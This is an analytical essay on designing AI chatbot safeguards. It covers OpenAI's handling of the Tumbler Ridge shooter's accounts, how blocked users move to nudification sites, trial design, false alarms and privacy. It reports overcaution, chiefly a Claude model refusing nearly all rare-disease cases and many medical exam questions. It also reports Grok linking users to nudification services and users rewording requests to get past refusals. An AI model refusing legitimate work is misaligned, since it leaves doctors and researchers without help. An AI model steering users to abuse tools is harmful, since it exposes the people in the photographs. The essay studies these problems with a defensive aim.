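Bans and reports to the police are the most severe measures a company has, and one case shows how both can fail. OpenAI banned Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account in June 2025. On 10 February 2026, she killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia.

The best source on how OpenAI handled the ChatGPT account linked to the B.C. mass shooter is a letter that O'Leary (2026), its vice president of global policy, sent to Canada's AI minister on 26 February. An automated system detected the account, and people then reviewed it to decide whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. They banned it but did not identify "credible and imminent planning", the threshold for a referral. CJDC-TV's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* quotes an OpenAI statement that its tools and investigators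 look for misuse "in furtherance of violent activities".

The letter does not describe what she wrote. eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account* mentions "troubling descriptions of violent scenarios", which could cover anything from a horror story to a plan. CP24's *ChatGPT account linked to B.C. mass shooter banned for violating policy* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed staff had considered a referral. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, which is a law firm's article and not neutral, relays a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen employees reviewed the activity and some wanted to contact the police.

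The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) confirmed that OpenAI contacted them after the shooting (*RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT*, 2026). Once the police had named the killer, OpenAI found that she had used a second ChatGPT account. Its system for spotting banned people who open new accounts had missed her. O'Leary does not say when the killer opened the second account or what she used it for, so the letter does not show whether it mattered to the attack.

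Even so, the second account shows the weakness of a ban, which applies to an account rather than a person. If someone can return with a new email address, she loses only a few minutes and learns to be more careful. The company also can't see what she is doing unless it recognises her when she comes back. A ban without a referral can therefore leave a dangerous person at large with nobody watching. This is a reason to improve the detection of repeat accounts, as OpenAI has promised to do, and to decide whether to ban and whether to refer together.

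Referral would have had to work differently here than it does against someone looking for abuse images, because the threat of arrest is unlikely to deter a person who is prepared to die. It could have helped only if the police had acted on the information, perhaps by visiting her or checking for weapons, and nobody can know whether they would have found grounds to do so. Situational prevention also had less to offer because the crime did not take place on ChatGPT, so the company was closer to a witness than to someone managing the place where it happened.

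OpenAI has since lowered its threshold. According to O'Leary, it made the criteria more flexible because someone may be about to commit violence without having discussed the target, means and timing with ChatGPT. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. She writes that under the new rules the company would refer the account it banned in June 2025. That may be true, but the claim was made with knowledge of what happened next. A harder test would be to give reviewers old cases without the outcomes and see how many they would refer.

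The letter dates the work with outside experts to "several months ago", so the criteria may have changed before the shooting. If they had, OpenAI could have rechecked its earlier bans and perhaps found this one. Birks and Clare suggested the same for old university essays. For threats of violence, a company could recheck only the accounts that reviewers had already considered referring, which would keep the numbers manageable.

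A lower threshold will also lead companies to report more people to the police who were only writing fiction or venting. With hundreds of millions of users, even a tiny error rate means many mistaken reports. Companies have no clear line for deciding which violent conversations to report. Reports of CSAM avoid much of this difficulty because the image itself is illegal and American companies are legally required to report it.

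Families and others affected may yet get a court to examine the original decision. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) covers lawsuits filed in April and September, and reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised to the town for not alerting the police. The claim in its title about executives' motives is an allegation. O'Leary also promised in the letter a direct point of contact with the Canadian police, more effort to calm distressed users, and referrals to local helplines. The last two measures might help earlier than a referral to the police could, before anyone has to decide whether a threat is credible.

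### Signals shared between companies

Better detection of repeat accounts only helps within one company. OpenAI has also joined Lantern, a Tech Coalition programme in which companies share signals about child sexual exploitation and abuse. A signal might be an email address or username linked to an account that broke the rules. The company that receives it is supposed to treat it as a lead and check its own records before acting.

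Sharing signals through Lantern could help companies connect steps in the crime script that they see separately. A chatbot company may see a man ask for help with messages to a child but never see him send them, while the social network sees the messages but may not recognise them as part of a crime. With a shared signal, either company might notice him sooner. Lantern could also raise the perceived risk of being caught if offenders learn that losing one account may draw attention to their others.

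The benefit depends on people reusing the same details. Most of the men interviewed about grooming had made little effort to hide who they were, so signals might well catch people like them, but would be less likely to catch forum members who open a new anonymous account for each purpose. A wrong signal could also lead several companies to suspect the same innocent person, which makes human review more important.

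Lantern would not have helped in Tumbler Ridge, because it covers child sexual exploitation and both of the killer's known accounts were with OpenAI. It would also do little about a pupil who makes a fake nude image of a classmate for the first time, since no company would yet have a signal to share.

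## Where do blocked users go, and how would a company know?

A pupil whose chatbot refuses to digitally undress a classmate can try the same request on another chatbot in seconds. He can also search for a website built for the purpose, whose operators want his business, or download an open-weight model and run it on his own computer, where nobody can monitor or ban him. If every blocked user did one of these things, a company's safeguards would protect its reputation but not the victims.

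The most serious objection to designing AI products this way is that blocked users may go elsewhere. The older research on displacement only partly answers it, because evaluators mostly checked whether burglary had moved to nearby streets, whereas a blocked chatbot user switches to another tool.

### The tools on offer

Nudification sites are cheap and easy to find. *Mapping the ‘Nudify’ Tools Ecosystem* (2026), a report by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a British research charity, identified 181 websites that could turn an uploaded photo of a real person into a sexual image. The sites typically offered one to five free pictures, and some then charged as little as a dollar per picture. British visitors could apparently open 163 of the sites, and two of those checked visitors' ages.

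The sites had about 40 million unique visitors a month. The number of abusers is likely smaller, because the list includes face-swapping and general picture-editing tools, which have innocent uses, and someone who visited three sites was probably counted three times.

More skilled users run open-weight models themselves. On 4chan and Telegram, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found more links to open-source software than to commercial sites. A user needs only a handful of photographs to adapt a general image model to reproduce a particular person's likeness. Researchers have found nearly 35,000 of these adapted models available to download.

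The sources of AI-made child abuse images are harder to establish. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026) counts 8,029 realistic images and videos in 2025, on the dark web and on mainstream commercial platforms, but doesn't identify which tools made them. Euronews (2026) reports that researchers saw offenders on the dark web building and trading custom models, which suggests that unguarded models are an important source.

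The evidence on videos suggests the same thing. The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* records 3,443 AI-made abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024, and notes that open-source video models became much more widely available during the year. It also warns that the total depends on where the foundation's analysts look. There seems to be no published breakdown by tool, so nobody can say what share of offenders a mainstream company could have stopped.

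### After a closure

Legal action has closed some nudification sites without obviously shrinking the market. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 sites in August 2024. *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that 11 sites had shut down by February 2026, at least in California. But Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* reports that ten leading sites had more than 10 million visits in October 2025, 4 per cent more than six months earlier. Clothoff, one of the best known, had more than doubled its earlier monthly average. If Clothoff is among the ten, the other nine must have lost visits overall, so one site's growth is not good evidence that the whole market is growing.

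Losing ordinary payment services has not put the sites out of business either. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found sites taking card payments through cryptocurrency companies or accepting Telegram's in-app currency, which customers can buy through Apple or Google. One site with over a million monthly visitors recruited people to collect payments through their personal accounts on services such as Venmo. These workarounds show that operators adapt, but not how many customers gave up when paying became more awkward.

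Australian figures give a rough idea of how much traffic moves to other services. In late 2025, after a warning from eSafety, a company withdrew three services that Australians had been visiting about 100,000 times a month. By March 2026, another service had nearly 40,000 Australian visits a month, after what eSafety calls a sharp increase over six months. Even if all those visits came from users of the three withdrawn services, they would replace only about 40 per cent of the lost traffic. But other services may also have grown, and some people may have used a VPN to reach the old ones. eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia* reports that a service with 50,000 monthly visits, along with two associated services, later restricted Australian access, so their users would have had to move again.

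The most direct study of displacement looks at deepfake sharing after two events in 2025. On 28 April the US House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, the law behind the 48-hour removal rule, and a week later the large deepfake site MrDeepfakes closed. In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tracked weekly posts on 4chan and two other sites, which they call A and B. To estimate what would have happened without these events, they built a "synthetic control" for each deepfake section. This was a weighted mix of the same site's other pornographic sections that had followed a similar trend before the closure.

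Afterwards, the deepfake section of Website A had 737 more posts a week than its synthetic control, and 111 more newly active contributors. The AI section of Website B gained 103 posts a week, and 4chan's request board gained 3,294. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts from that board, 86 per cent were requests for a sexual fake.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that activity mainly moved between platforms rather than fell, but their own figures suggest that much of the increase elsewhere was not displacement. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts in seven years, or about 134 a week, and the weekly increase on Website A alone was more than five times that. The extra contributors on Website A add up to more than 2,500 over 23 weeks, but only 1,880 people had ever posted media on MrDeepfakes. Some MrDeepfakes visitors who had never posted may have started posting elsewhere, and the site may have been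 busier towards the end. But better AI tools would also increase deepfakes without affecting other pornography, so comparing the two can't rule out that explanation. Website A had also begun to outpace the comparison in mid-March, well before MrDeepfakes closed.

The study shows that sexual deepfakes kept spreading after a major site closed, but it did not follow the site's users, so it can't show how many moved elsewhere and how many stopped.

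### ChatGPT and reported cybercrime

If criminals could always find an equally good tool, the arrival of a new one would make little difference to crime. Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tested whether reports of cybercrime rose when ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. They fitted the weekly number of reports, *Y*, to an equation of this form:

$$Y_t = \beta_0 + \beta_1 t + \beta_2 D_t + \beta_3 (t - t_0) D_t + \varepsilon_t$$

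Here *t* is the week, *t*₀ is the week of the release, and *D* is 0 before the release and 1 after it. The existing trend is β₁, any sudden jump is β₂, and any later change in the trend is β₃. The last term is random error.

In a database of internet addresses reported for malicious activity, the jump was 1.12 million a week above the roughly 4.6 million expected from the earlier trend. On a second site, reports of cryptocurrency scams jumped by 722 a week above the expected 950 or so, and then grew faster than before.

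The jumps are large, but the study can't show that ChatGPT caused them. Its main analyses use one date and no comparison series, so anything else that changed around the same time could be responsible. For instance, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed that same month, which could have led to more scams and more reports of them. Luu and Samuel allowed for the price of Bitcoin, but that wouldn't capture everything FTX's customers went through. More organisations may also have begun reporting to the databases.

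An immediate jump is also a little suspicious, because criminals would have needed time to learn what ChatGPT could do. A useful comparison would be a type of cybercrime that a chatbot can't help with. If that had jumped too, ChatGPT would be an unlikely explanation.

### Why some users stop

Defenders of safeguards reply that switching takes knowledge, money or equipment. Running an image model at home requires a suitable computer and some patience, and a fraudster who moves to a weaker model may have to do more of the writing himself. But the AI Security Institute's fraud tests suggest that he would meet fewer refusals.

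Lack of technical knowledge is becoming less of an obstacle to nudification. A report quoted by Euronews found that single applications could now produce abuse images, "removing the need for technical expertise". A person without the skill can also ask someone who has it. On 4chan, users post photographs of women they know, and others digitally undress the women for free, apparently to win the admiration of people who call them "wizards". Money isn't much of an obstacle either when the first few pictures are free.

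The better argument for expecting blocked users to give up is that many act on impulse. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted more than 428,000 posts asking Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance between November 2025 and 1 April 2026, most of them between late December and 11 January. After X introduced restrictions, Grok appeared to stop complying, and requests fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. Many people evidently stopped asking Grok once they no longer got a picture, though the novelty was also fading, and the count doesn't show who went to another tool.

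In *(Don’t) Look at This Photograph*, a report for the research company Graphika, Patane found that some X users asked Grok which app had altered a picture or which was best at it. Grok named nudification services and linked to them. A chatbot that refuses to undress someone in a picture should not recommend a service that will, and unlike most displacement, this is within the company's control.

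### How much partial displacement leaves

Some blocked users will move to another tool, so a safeguard's net benefit depends on how many move and how many succeed there. Suppose 1,000 attempts to misuse a product would have succeeded, and a new safeguard stops 800 of them. If 30 per cent of those 800 attempts move to another tool, and 60 per cent of those 240 succeed, 144 offences happen elsewhere. The safeguard has still prevented 800 − 144 = 656 offences.

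In general, if *N* attempts would have succeeded, *b* is the share the safeguard stops, *m* is the share of those that move and *s* is the share of movers that succeed, then

$$\text{offences prevented} = N \times b \times (1 - m s)$$

| Change to the example | Offences prevented |
|---|---|
| None | 656 |
| The safeguard stops 400 instead of 800 | 328 |
| 60% move instead of 30% | 512 |
| Every mover succeeds | 560 |
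| Every blocked user moves, and 60% succeed | 320 |
| 90% move, and 95% of those succeed | 116 |

The result depends most on the share of attempts the safeguard stops. Halving that share worsens the result about as much as having every blocked user move elsewhere. A company that counts a refused prompt as a stopped offence will greatly overestimate the share, because a person who rewords the request and succeeds on the fifth try has not been stopped.

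The share of blocked users who move elsewhere affects the result less but is much harder to know. It also varies between types of offenders. The last row could describe people who commit fraud for a living, and for them the objection is nearly right.

The calculation treats all offences as equally serious, but someone who leaves a chatbot for a dedicated site may make a pornographic video instead of a picture. Even so, in the original example, each displaced offence would have to do more than five and a half times as much harm (800/144) to cancel the whole benefit.

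### The contest between designers and offenders

These shares will change over time. Paul Ekblom, a British criminologist who worked at the Home Office, describes crime prevention as an arms race. Designers block a method, offenders look for a way round it, and the designers have to respond. New technology keeps helping one side or the other. He advises designers to expect any measure to become less effective, anticipate the offender's next move, and make products they can upgrade. The Police Foundation's *Modes of Prevention* (2026) uses a biologist's name for this process, taken from Lewis Carroll's Red Queen, who had to keep running to stay in the same place.

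Nudification services have adapted in this way to advertising rules. Patane found that their adverts had replaced explicit words such as "undress" with promises of "spicy" or "naughty" videos. Some of the pages the adverts linked to contained code meant to show a harmless site to automated checkers and the real one to human visitors.

A newer method hides the purpose of the whole app. Bot Mutiny's *Nudify Apps Network* (2026) summarises a WIRED investigation of more than 400 connected apps and domains that posed as everyday tools, such as language tutors and workout coaches. Once installed, each app contacted a server, whose response determined whether the app showed its innocent version or a generator of sexual deepfakes. Arriving through one of the network's Facebook or Instagram adverts seems to have been one trigger for the generator. An app-store reviewer who downloaded the app directly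 might therefore have seen only innocent content, such as pet portraits.

Unlike a carmaker, an AI company that runs its own model can fix a weakness overnight. But an evaluation that ends after two weeks may cover only the period before offenders find a way around the fix.

### Testing a safeguard

Suppose a company wants to test a reminder that tells people uploading a photo that their account can identify them. It could show the reminder to a random half of accounts and compare how many in each half obtain a nude image of a real person. It should count everyone in both halves, because counting only people who went on to ask for such an image would leave out those the reminder deterred.

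Some measures are difficult to confine to half the accounts because people talk about them or the press reports them. In that case, the company could introduce the measure country by country, in random order, and compare countries that have it with those that don't have it yet. It could also repeat the analysis on countries where nothing changed, as if they had the measure. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro did a similar check, treating each of the other sections in turn as if the closure had affected it. If the method finds a large effect in the unchanged countries too, the original result is weak evidence that the measure had an effect.

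A better main outcome than blocked prompts would be whether each person eventually got what he wanted, by any wording, within a month or more. Reports from victims would be closer still to the harm, but they are rare, so a trial that uses them has to be much bigger. As an invented example, suppose half of would-be abusers succeed without the safeguard, and the safeguard cuts that share by a fifth, to 40 per cent. A trial needs about 400 would-be abusers in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. If only 1 per cent of attempts lead to a victim's report, detecting the same proportional fall in reports takes about 35,000 in each group.

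The company also has to recognise people who come back. Someone who opens a second account after a suspension may be assigned to the other group in the trial, while his first account goes unused and looks like a success. Assigning all accounts that share a device or payment card to the same group would reduce this problem, though a careful offender can change both.

Meta's record with advertisers shows why repeat checks matter. *Meta ran at least 11,000 ads for AI nudifiers this year* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that the company eventually removed 85.7 per cent of the 11,336 nudification adverts in an audit, but that 5,909 of the adverts promoted domains or publishers that Indicator had previously documented and shared with Meta. Meta described the findings as another case of criminals adapting their tactics, which is hard to accept for advertisers it already knew about.

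Even a perfect trial inside one product can't measure displacement to another unless companies share data. A company running a trial could give a second company scrambled identifiers for people who had asked for abusive images, both in the group with the safeguard and in the group without it. The second company could return only the number in each group who later made similar requests there. Because some people use both products anyway, only the difference between the groups would show movement caused by the safeguard. If a safeguard deters people before they ask, the comparison would have to cover everyone in the trial, which would mean sharing far more data about innocent users.

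The Lantern programme does not cover fraud or the nudification of adults, and the operators of nudification sites have no reason to cooperate. To see whether users moved to these sites, researchers would have to rely on web-traffic estimates, records of searches for the sites, or surveys of young people. Introducing the safeguard country by country would help, because if many users are moving, traffic from each country should rise shortly after the safeguard arrives there.

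### The unprotected control group

A trial like this leaves a safeguard off for some users, which mostly puts other people at risk. A girl could be harmed by a classmate in the control group without ever having agreed to take part. Switching off a working filter for child abuse images to see what happens would be indefensible and probably illegal.

Companies can usually avoid this by testing one safeguard against another instead of against no safeguard. Google compared a new notice with its old one, and Ahmia compared nine messages, so nobody in either test lost a protection they already had. A company could keep its refusals and filters for everyone and randomise only an addition, such as a longer suspension or a different explanation. It would learn whether the addition helps, but not how much the original safeguards achieve.

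Withholding a new measure from a control group is easier to justify when there is real doubt that the measure works, or when the company can't introduce it everywhere at once. A company that already had good evidence for a safeguard could not fairly withhold it from half its users just to get a more precise estimate of its effect. Someone outside the product team should approve the plan, and the company should agree in advance how clear a benefit would have to be to end the trial early.

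### What companies publish

AI companies publish refusal rates on test prompts, accounts of misuse they have caught, and counts of bans or reports to the authorities. None of this shows what blocked users did next. No AI company seems to have published an estimate of how many moved to another tool, or a randomised trial measuring a safeguard's effect on abuse.

eSafety (2026) reports that two companion chatbot services, Chub AI and Nomi, did not do the more basic work of red-teaming all the models they used. Google's study of its notice for CSAM searches is a decent example for companies that want to publish, because it reported its own weaknesses along with the result.

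## What do these safeguards cost people who mean no harm?

Many of the people whom a chatbot's safeguards stop have done nothing wrong, because abuse is rare and even an accurate filter flags some harmless users. The harm to them depends on how the product responds. A needless warning wastes a few seconds, while a needless report to the police can do someone serious harm.

### Rare abuse and false alarms

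Suppose that 0.1 per cent of a million conversations are abusive, and that a classifier flags 95 per cent of the abusive conversations and 1 per cent of the harmless ones. It flags 950 of the 1,000 abusive conversations and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only about 9 per cent of the conversations it flags are abusive. These figures are illustrative.

In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are abusive, *s* the share of abuse the classifier catches and *f* the share of harmless conversations it wrongly flags, then

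$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{p s}{p s + (1-p) f}$$

A company can improve the balance between correct and wrong flags by using a better classifier or by checking flagged items a second time. The last row of this table assumes that the second check confirms 90 per cent of the correct flags and 5 per cent of the wrong ones.

| Arrangement | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share right |
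|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with 1% false positives | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Classifier with 0.1% false positives | 950 | 999 | 49% |
| First classifier plus a second check | 855 | About 500 | 63% |

The second check also lets 95 more abusive conversations through, and it helps only if it makes different mistakes from the classifier. Another model trained on similar data may wrongly flag the same horror story. A person would probably judge better, but reviewing all 10,940 flags at two minutes each would take about 365 hours, and the reviewer would read 9,990 harmless conversations.

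The company can also respond more mildly. Suppose each conversation belongs to a different user and everyone flagged sees a warning. If the warning stops a third of the abusers, roughly the effect of the better messages in the first honeypot trial, about 32 harmless users see an unnecessary notice for each abuser it stops. That seems acceptable if the notice is polite and lets them carry on. Banning people on the same evidence would take accounts away from 9,990 innocent users to remove 950 abusers. Reporting them all to the police would be worse, because the company could not undo a search of an innocent person's home. Even after the second check, more than a third of the reports would be about innocent people.

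False alarms also add up for frequent users. If each harmless conversation has an independent 1 per cent chance of being falsely flagged, someone who has 200 of them in a year has an 87 per cent chance of at least one false flag. Real errors fall more often on people who keep returning to the same subjects, such as child-protection workers and crime novelists. Penalties that grow with repetition, like ChatGPT's, make sense against persistent abusers, but someone should first check whether the user's job explains the repeated flags.

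### Who gets refused

Models sometimes refuse a harmless request because it looks like a harmful one, which researchers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", which is a question about stopping a computer program.

Average refusal rates for harmless requests are often low. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) reports 40,800 tests of six leading models, using 400 books. Half were books that people had tried to restrict in the United States, such as *Beloved* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*. The models declined to discuss these books in 0.07 per cent of cases, but they added cautionary language 8 to 15 percentage points more often than they did for the other books. A teacher planning a lesson on *Beloved* would almost certainly get an answer, though perhaps with a warning she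 didn't need.

A low average refusal rate can hide higher rates for some groups. *HealMed* (2026) tested four commercial models on medical questions in nine languages. GPT-4o refused 0.44 per cent of questions overall, but 2 per cent in Zulu and none in English. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) gave 20 models 610 conversations about mental health, and only two models refused any. Claude Opus 5 refused ten, mostly questions about psychiatric medication and requests written as if by clinicians about their patients. Claude Fable 5 refused three.

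Fable 5 did far worse on biomedical questions. In *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) found that it refused 17.4 per cent of questions styled on the American medical licensing exam and 1,115 of 1,122 rare-disease cases. Two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 refused none of the rare-disease cases and almost none of the exam questions. Fable 5 failed to answer 258 exam questions correctly, mainly because it refused them, and all three other models correctly answered the same 215 of those. When the researchers removed the clinical framing from the rare-disease prompt, Fable 5 still refused 91 per cent of the cases it had refused before.

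The cause of the refusals is uncertain. On two of the tests they were concentrated in basic science, which suggests a filter against biological misuse, but the rare-disease refusals followed a different pattern. According to Anthropic's documentation, an older model takes over when a query triggers the safeguards, but Okonkwo and colleagues saw no sign of this in 1,945 refusals. They used Anthropic's developer interface, so a doctor using the ordinary chatbot might have a different experience. The tests also predate Fable 5.2. Still, these results suggest that strong defences can hinder doctors and researchers.

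Explaining a legitimate purpose does not always help. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found that small models refused more when the prompt invoked legal authority. It also cites a cybersecurity study in which stating explicit authorisation increased refusals. But in the AI Security Institute's fraud tests, models gave more help when the prompt disguised the criminal purpose. The models and subjects differed, but a safeguard that refuses honest professionals while helping people with a good cover story encourages deception.

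Safeguards can also hinder researchers who study violence. In *Can LLMs Understand the Impact of Trauma?*, Zhu, Stringfield and colleagues (2026) used two small Llama models to identify themes in interviews with 21 Black men who had survived shootings and other violent injuries. They report that the models' guardrails led to "substantial narrative erasure", meaning that parts of the men's accounts dropped out of the analysis. These are old models that run on modest hardware, so the result is weak evidence about the best chatbots. But the researchers chose models they could run on university servers because the interviews were sensitive, and others with confidential material may face the same choice.

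The evidence is thinner for fiction writers. *Lighting Up or Dimming Down?* (2026) reports preliminary findings that safety training may narrow what a writer can do with a model. A novelist can usually write a scene without the model, so the harm is smaller than for someone who needs help urgently.

People in distress probably face the greatest risk from these safeguards. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That" (2026)* asked child-safety experts to assess pairs of chatbot answers to invented messages. In one message, a child wants to leave home with a little brother without anyone noticing. One model refused and another answered. Instructions for slipping out unseen could put two children in danger, but a bare refusal could leave them in a dangerous home. A good answer would ask whether they are safe and tell them whom to contact.

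*Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) argues that an abrupt refusal can harm someone in severe distress, and quotes users who felt they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), which draws on the experiences of users and mental health professionals, recommends that chatbots keep appropriate limits without adding to distress or blocking access to care. The advice is sensible, but neither measures how often a refusal makes someone worse off.

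A company that reduces its chatbot's refusals without improving its answers could give survivors of abuse more bad advice. *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe* (2026) examined 250 chatbot responses to questions about abuse through technology, such as a partner's use of spyware, and found damaging guidance in 19.6 per cent of them. A chatbot might recommend removing the spyware without accounting for the risk that the abuser would notice and become violent, or that the victim would lose evidence.

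A man who asks for help because his sexual thoughts about children worry him may get a refusal and a threat instead, and never ask anyone again. Fear already keeps some people who search for CSAM from seeking help, and some people who have never searched for it may have the same fear.

A test for wrongful refusals also needs to include requests that a model should refuse, because a model that refuses nothing would otherwise get a perfect score. *RefusalBench* (2026) therefore adds 15 clearly harmful biology prompts to its 141 ordinary research prompts, and sets a target for well-aligned models of refusing at least 95 per cent of the harmful ones. A company testing protections against fraud or nudification could likewise test both harmful requests and harmless ones, including questions from survivors and clinicians among the harmless ones.

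### Suspicion, exclusion and root causes

Ethical objections to situational crime prevention long predate chatbots. Critics complain that the approach treats ordinary people as suspects, shuts some of them out, encourages surveillance and distracts attention from why people offend. Von Hirsch, Garland and Wakefield brought together 12 criminologists, including Clarke, to discuss these objections in *Ethical and Social Perspectives on Situational Crime Prevention* (2000).

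Clarke (2005), in *Seven Misconceptions of Situational Crime Prevention*, answers the common criticisms of situational measures. He argues that they reduce crime quickly, which benefits society even if the deeper causes of crime remain, and that they protect the poor as much as the wealthy. The second claim is hard to accept as a general rule, because a gated estate protects those who can afford to live there. Petersen devotes a chapter of *Ethics and Situational Crime Prevention* to displacement and unequal protection around such places.

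The objection that safeguards treat users as suspects applies to some chatbot safeguards and not to others. If a photo editor cannot undress anyone, nobody has to check who is using it or why. Similarly, a fence on a motorway bridge stops people from dropping rocks on cars without placing anyone under suspicion or recording who crosses. A classifier that scans every conversation treats everyone as a possible offender, at least briefly. A human reviewer who reads a flagged conversation intrudes much further.

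However, applying safeguards to everyone avoids having to single out people who seem likely to offend. eSafety advises that no standard offender profile exists, which suggests that a company would often choose the wrong people. Some philosophers add that excluding a person because of a prediction denies him the chance to choose to behave well. A small obstacle for every user avoids that problem, and a ban based on past conduct at least responds to something the person did.

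A related objection is that refraining from wrongdoing has moral worth only if people have the opportunity to do wrong. Even if this is true, someone whose chatbot won't make a fake nude image of a classmate still has plenty of other chances to treat her decently, and she should not have to risk humiliation so that he can exercise restraint.

Exclusion is a more serious problem for chatbots. Reserving a cybersecurity tool for verified professionals may keep out an independent researcher with no employer to vouch for her. Bans can cut people off from a product they use for work or study. But these safeguards can also protect people beyond the product's users, which a gated estate does less for people outside its gates. Leaving out a nudification feature, for example, protects people in photographs whether or not they have an account.

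Critics are right that a refusal doesn't address root causes, such as why some boys think it is funny to humiliate a girl. *Situational crime prevention or getting to the root causes of crime?* (2025) discusses this objection in connection with hostile design, which shapes public spaces to exclude particular activities or groups. An AI company can do little about attitudes in a school, but it can stop supplying humiliating pictures while teachers and parents work on those attitudes. The objection would be stronger if a school cut its lessons on consent because it assumed the software had solved the problem.

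### Does the approach assume too much calculation?

The sociologist Keith Hayward (2007), in *Situational Crime Prevention and its Discontents*, accepts that situational crime prevention works well against theft and similar crimes, but thinks it is limited against "expressive" ones, which people commit for excitement, anger or status. Someone on a drinking binge doesn't notice he has had too much until he already has, so he is hardly weighing pros and cons as he drinks. Hayward also cites a researcher who concluded from an experiment on alcohol and anger that rational choice may explain only "cool-headed" behaviour.

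Some measures add to the thrill of offending. Joyriders often see speed cameras as a challenge, and some graffiti artists and skateboarders admit that signs forbidding what they do attract them. Hayward wants to keep rational choice theory but broaden its idea of rationality to include pleasure and meaning, since a bank robber gains status among other criminals as well as money.

Farrell (2010), in *Situational crime prevention and its discontents*, replies that situational measures apply in many ways to expressive and irrational crimes, which he says fit readily into a framework of choice. He also argues that Hayward's alternative, cultural criminology, offers little to help reduce crime. Hayward (2012), in *A response to Farrell*, rejects that verdict but says he is not attacking situational prevention outright.

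Farrell is more convincing than Hayward on whether situational measures can work on emotional acts. Suicide is usually far from a cool calculation, yet many fewer people died by suicide when the gas supply became less toxic. Removing the means can work even when the person isn't weighing the consequences. Hayward's criticism is stronger against measures such as a warning about arrest, which rely on people stopping to think even when they are angry or aroused.

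On chatbots, nudification is often an expressive offence, committed for a laugh, for revenge or to impress friends. That is a reason to leave out the feature rather than threaten the user. Hayward's point about thrills also applies to people who treat a refusal as a puzzle and enjoy beating it. A company can make beating refusals less rewarding by keeping them dull and fixing published tricks quickly, though nobody seems to have tested whether this deters such people.

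### Reading people's conversations

The case for monitoring is that some abuse becomes visible only over several messages, and that software can find victims whom nobody has reported. NCMEC received more than 20 million reports from online services in 2024. According to eSafety, over 51,000 of NCMEC's reports went to the police because they were urgent or a child was in imminent danger. These were only about one in 400 reports, and most probably had nothing to do with chatbots, but their number is still a strong argument for monitoring.

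People tell chatbots things they would not post on a social network. Some users quoted in *Even GPT Can Reject Me* call a chatbot "an emotional sanctuary". *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI* (2026) notes that it is unclear how companies' moderation rules classify abortion where it is a crime. A woman who suspects that someone might read or report her question about abortion may not ask it, even if the company would never have flagged it, and counts of false positives don't include questions that people were too afraid to ask.

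Companies can make monitoring less intrusive without giving it up. They can use software that scans only for a few serious offences, which they name publicly. A reviewer can start with the flagged passage, without the user's name, and see more only if it looks abusive. The company can delete the records of false alarms soon afterwards. It would lose some evidence by doing so, because an innocent-looking message occasionally makes sense only beside others that the company has already deleted. That loss seems acceptable for most of what people discuss with a chatbot.

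### Proving one's age

Age assurance could keep children away from a chatbot's riskier features, which would also protect their classmates. But checking everyone's age means adults have to show their faces or documents too. An adult who looks young and has no identity papers may be shut out. Stored documents can also be stolen, and they can link people's names to their most private questions.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, a report for an American technology-policy think tank, Ambrose (2026) opposes age checks for all users. She proposes an optional "child flag" that a parent sets once on a device. Apps and websites with age-restricted content would have to check for the flag and block that content on flagged devices, and chatbots would not have to collect more personal information.

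The child flag intrudes much less on adults' privacy, but it protects only children whose parents turn it on, and a teenager can borrow an unflagged phone. It would also reveal to some apps and websites that the user is a child. Honest companies would find that information useful, but dishonest ones might misuse it. For a chatbot, the best compromise is probably to honour the flag everywhere and ask for proof of age only when someone wants a risky feature. Adults could then ask about a rash or a divorce without showing identification.

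### A proportionality test

Petersen argues that a measure can prevent crime effectively and still be wrong, for example because it harms more people than it helps. A designer could check for this by asking five questions before adding a safeguard:

1. Which specific abuse will it reduce, how serious is that abuse, and what is the evidence that it will work?
2. Would a measure that watches or excludes fewer people work nearly as well?
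3. In a million ordinary conversations, how many innocent people will it affect, and who are they?
4. Is the response mild enough for the number of mistakes?
5. How can someone who has done nothing wrong find out what happened and get it reversed quickly?

The numbers in the third and fourth questions will be estimates at first. After launch, the designer should replace them with measurements and drop the safeguard if it burdens well-meaning users much more than expected.

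Removing a product's ability to undress real people in photographs passes easily. The harm is serious, the measure requires no monitoring of users, and the few people it inconveniences, such as some medical illustrators, have other tools. Matching uploads against known abuse images also passes, although it checks every picture, because the offence is grave and very few innocent pictures will match. Banning an account after a single flag from the classifier in the first example fails the fourth question, since about nine in ten of the bans would be mistakes.

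Reading every affectionate message to catch romance scammers is more intrusive than necessary, because a rate limit would slow the scammers down without anyone reading the messages.

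## What leads companies to build safeguards in?

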